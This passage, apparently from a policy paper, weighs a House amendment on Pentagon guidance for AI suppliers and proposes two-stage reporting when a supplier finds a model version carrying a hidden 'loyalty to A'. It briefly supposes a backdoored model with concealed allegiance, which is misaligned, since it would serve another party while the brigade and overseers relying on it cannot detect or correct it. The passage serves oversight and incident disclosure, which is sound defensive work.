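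The least demanding proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Jackson of Texas offered in June. It would have the Pentagon publish voluntary guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual activity, and report to Congress by July 2028. Suppliers wouldn't have to report incidents either. This would avoid most of the cost and the risk of leaks, but a supplier that found a loyalty to A could keep it secret.

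A two-stage report would probably work better than either extreme. Within a few hours, the supplier would send the department, the inspector general and both committees the affected version's hash, the time of discovery and a one-line description. This notice would take little effort and reveal almost nothing about the method, but it would be enough for the brigade to stop relying on that version. The full account could follow within days, to a smaller group that excludes anyone under suspicion.
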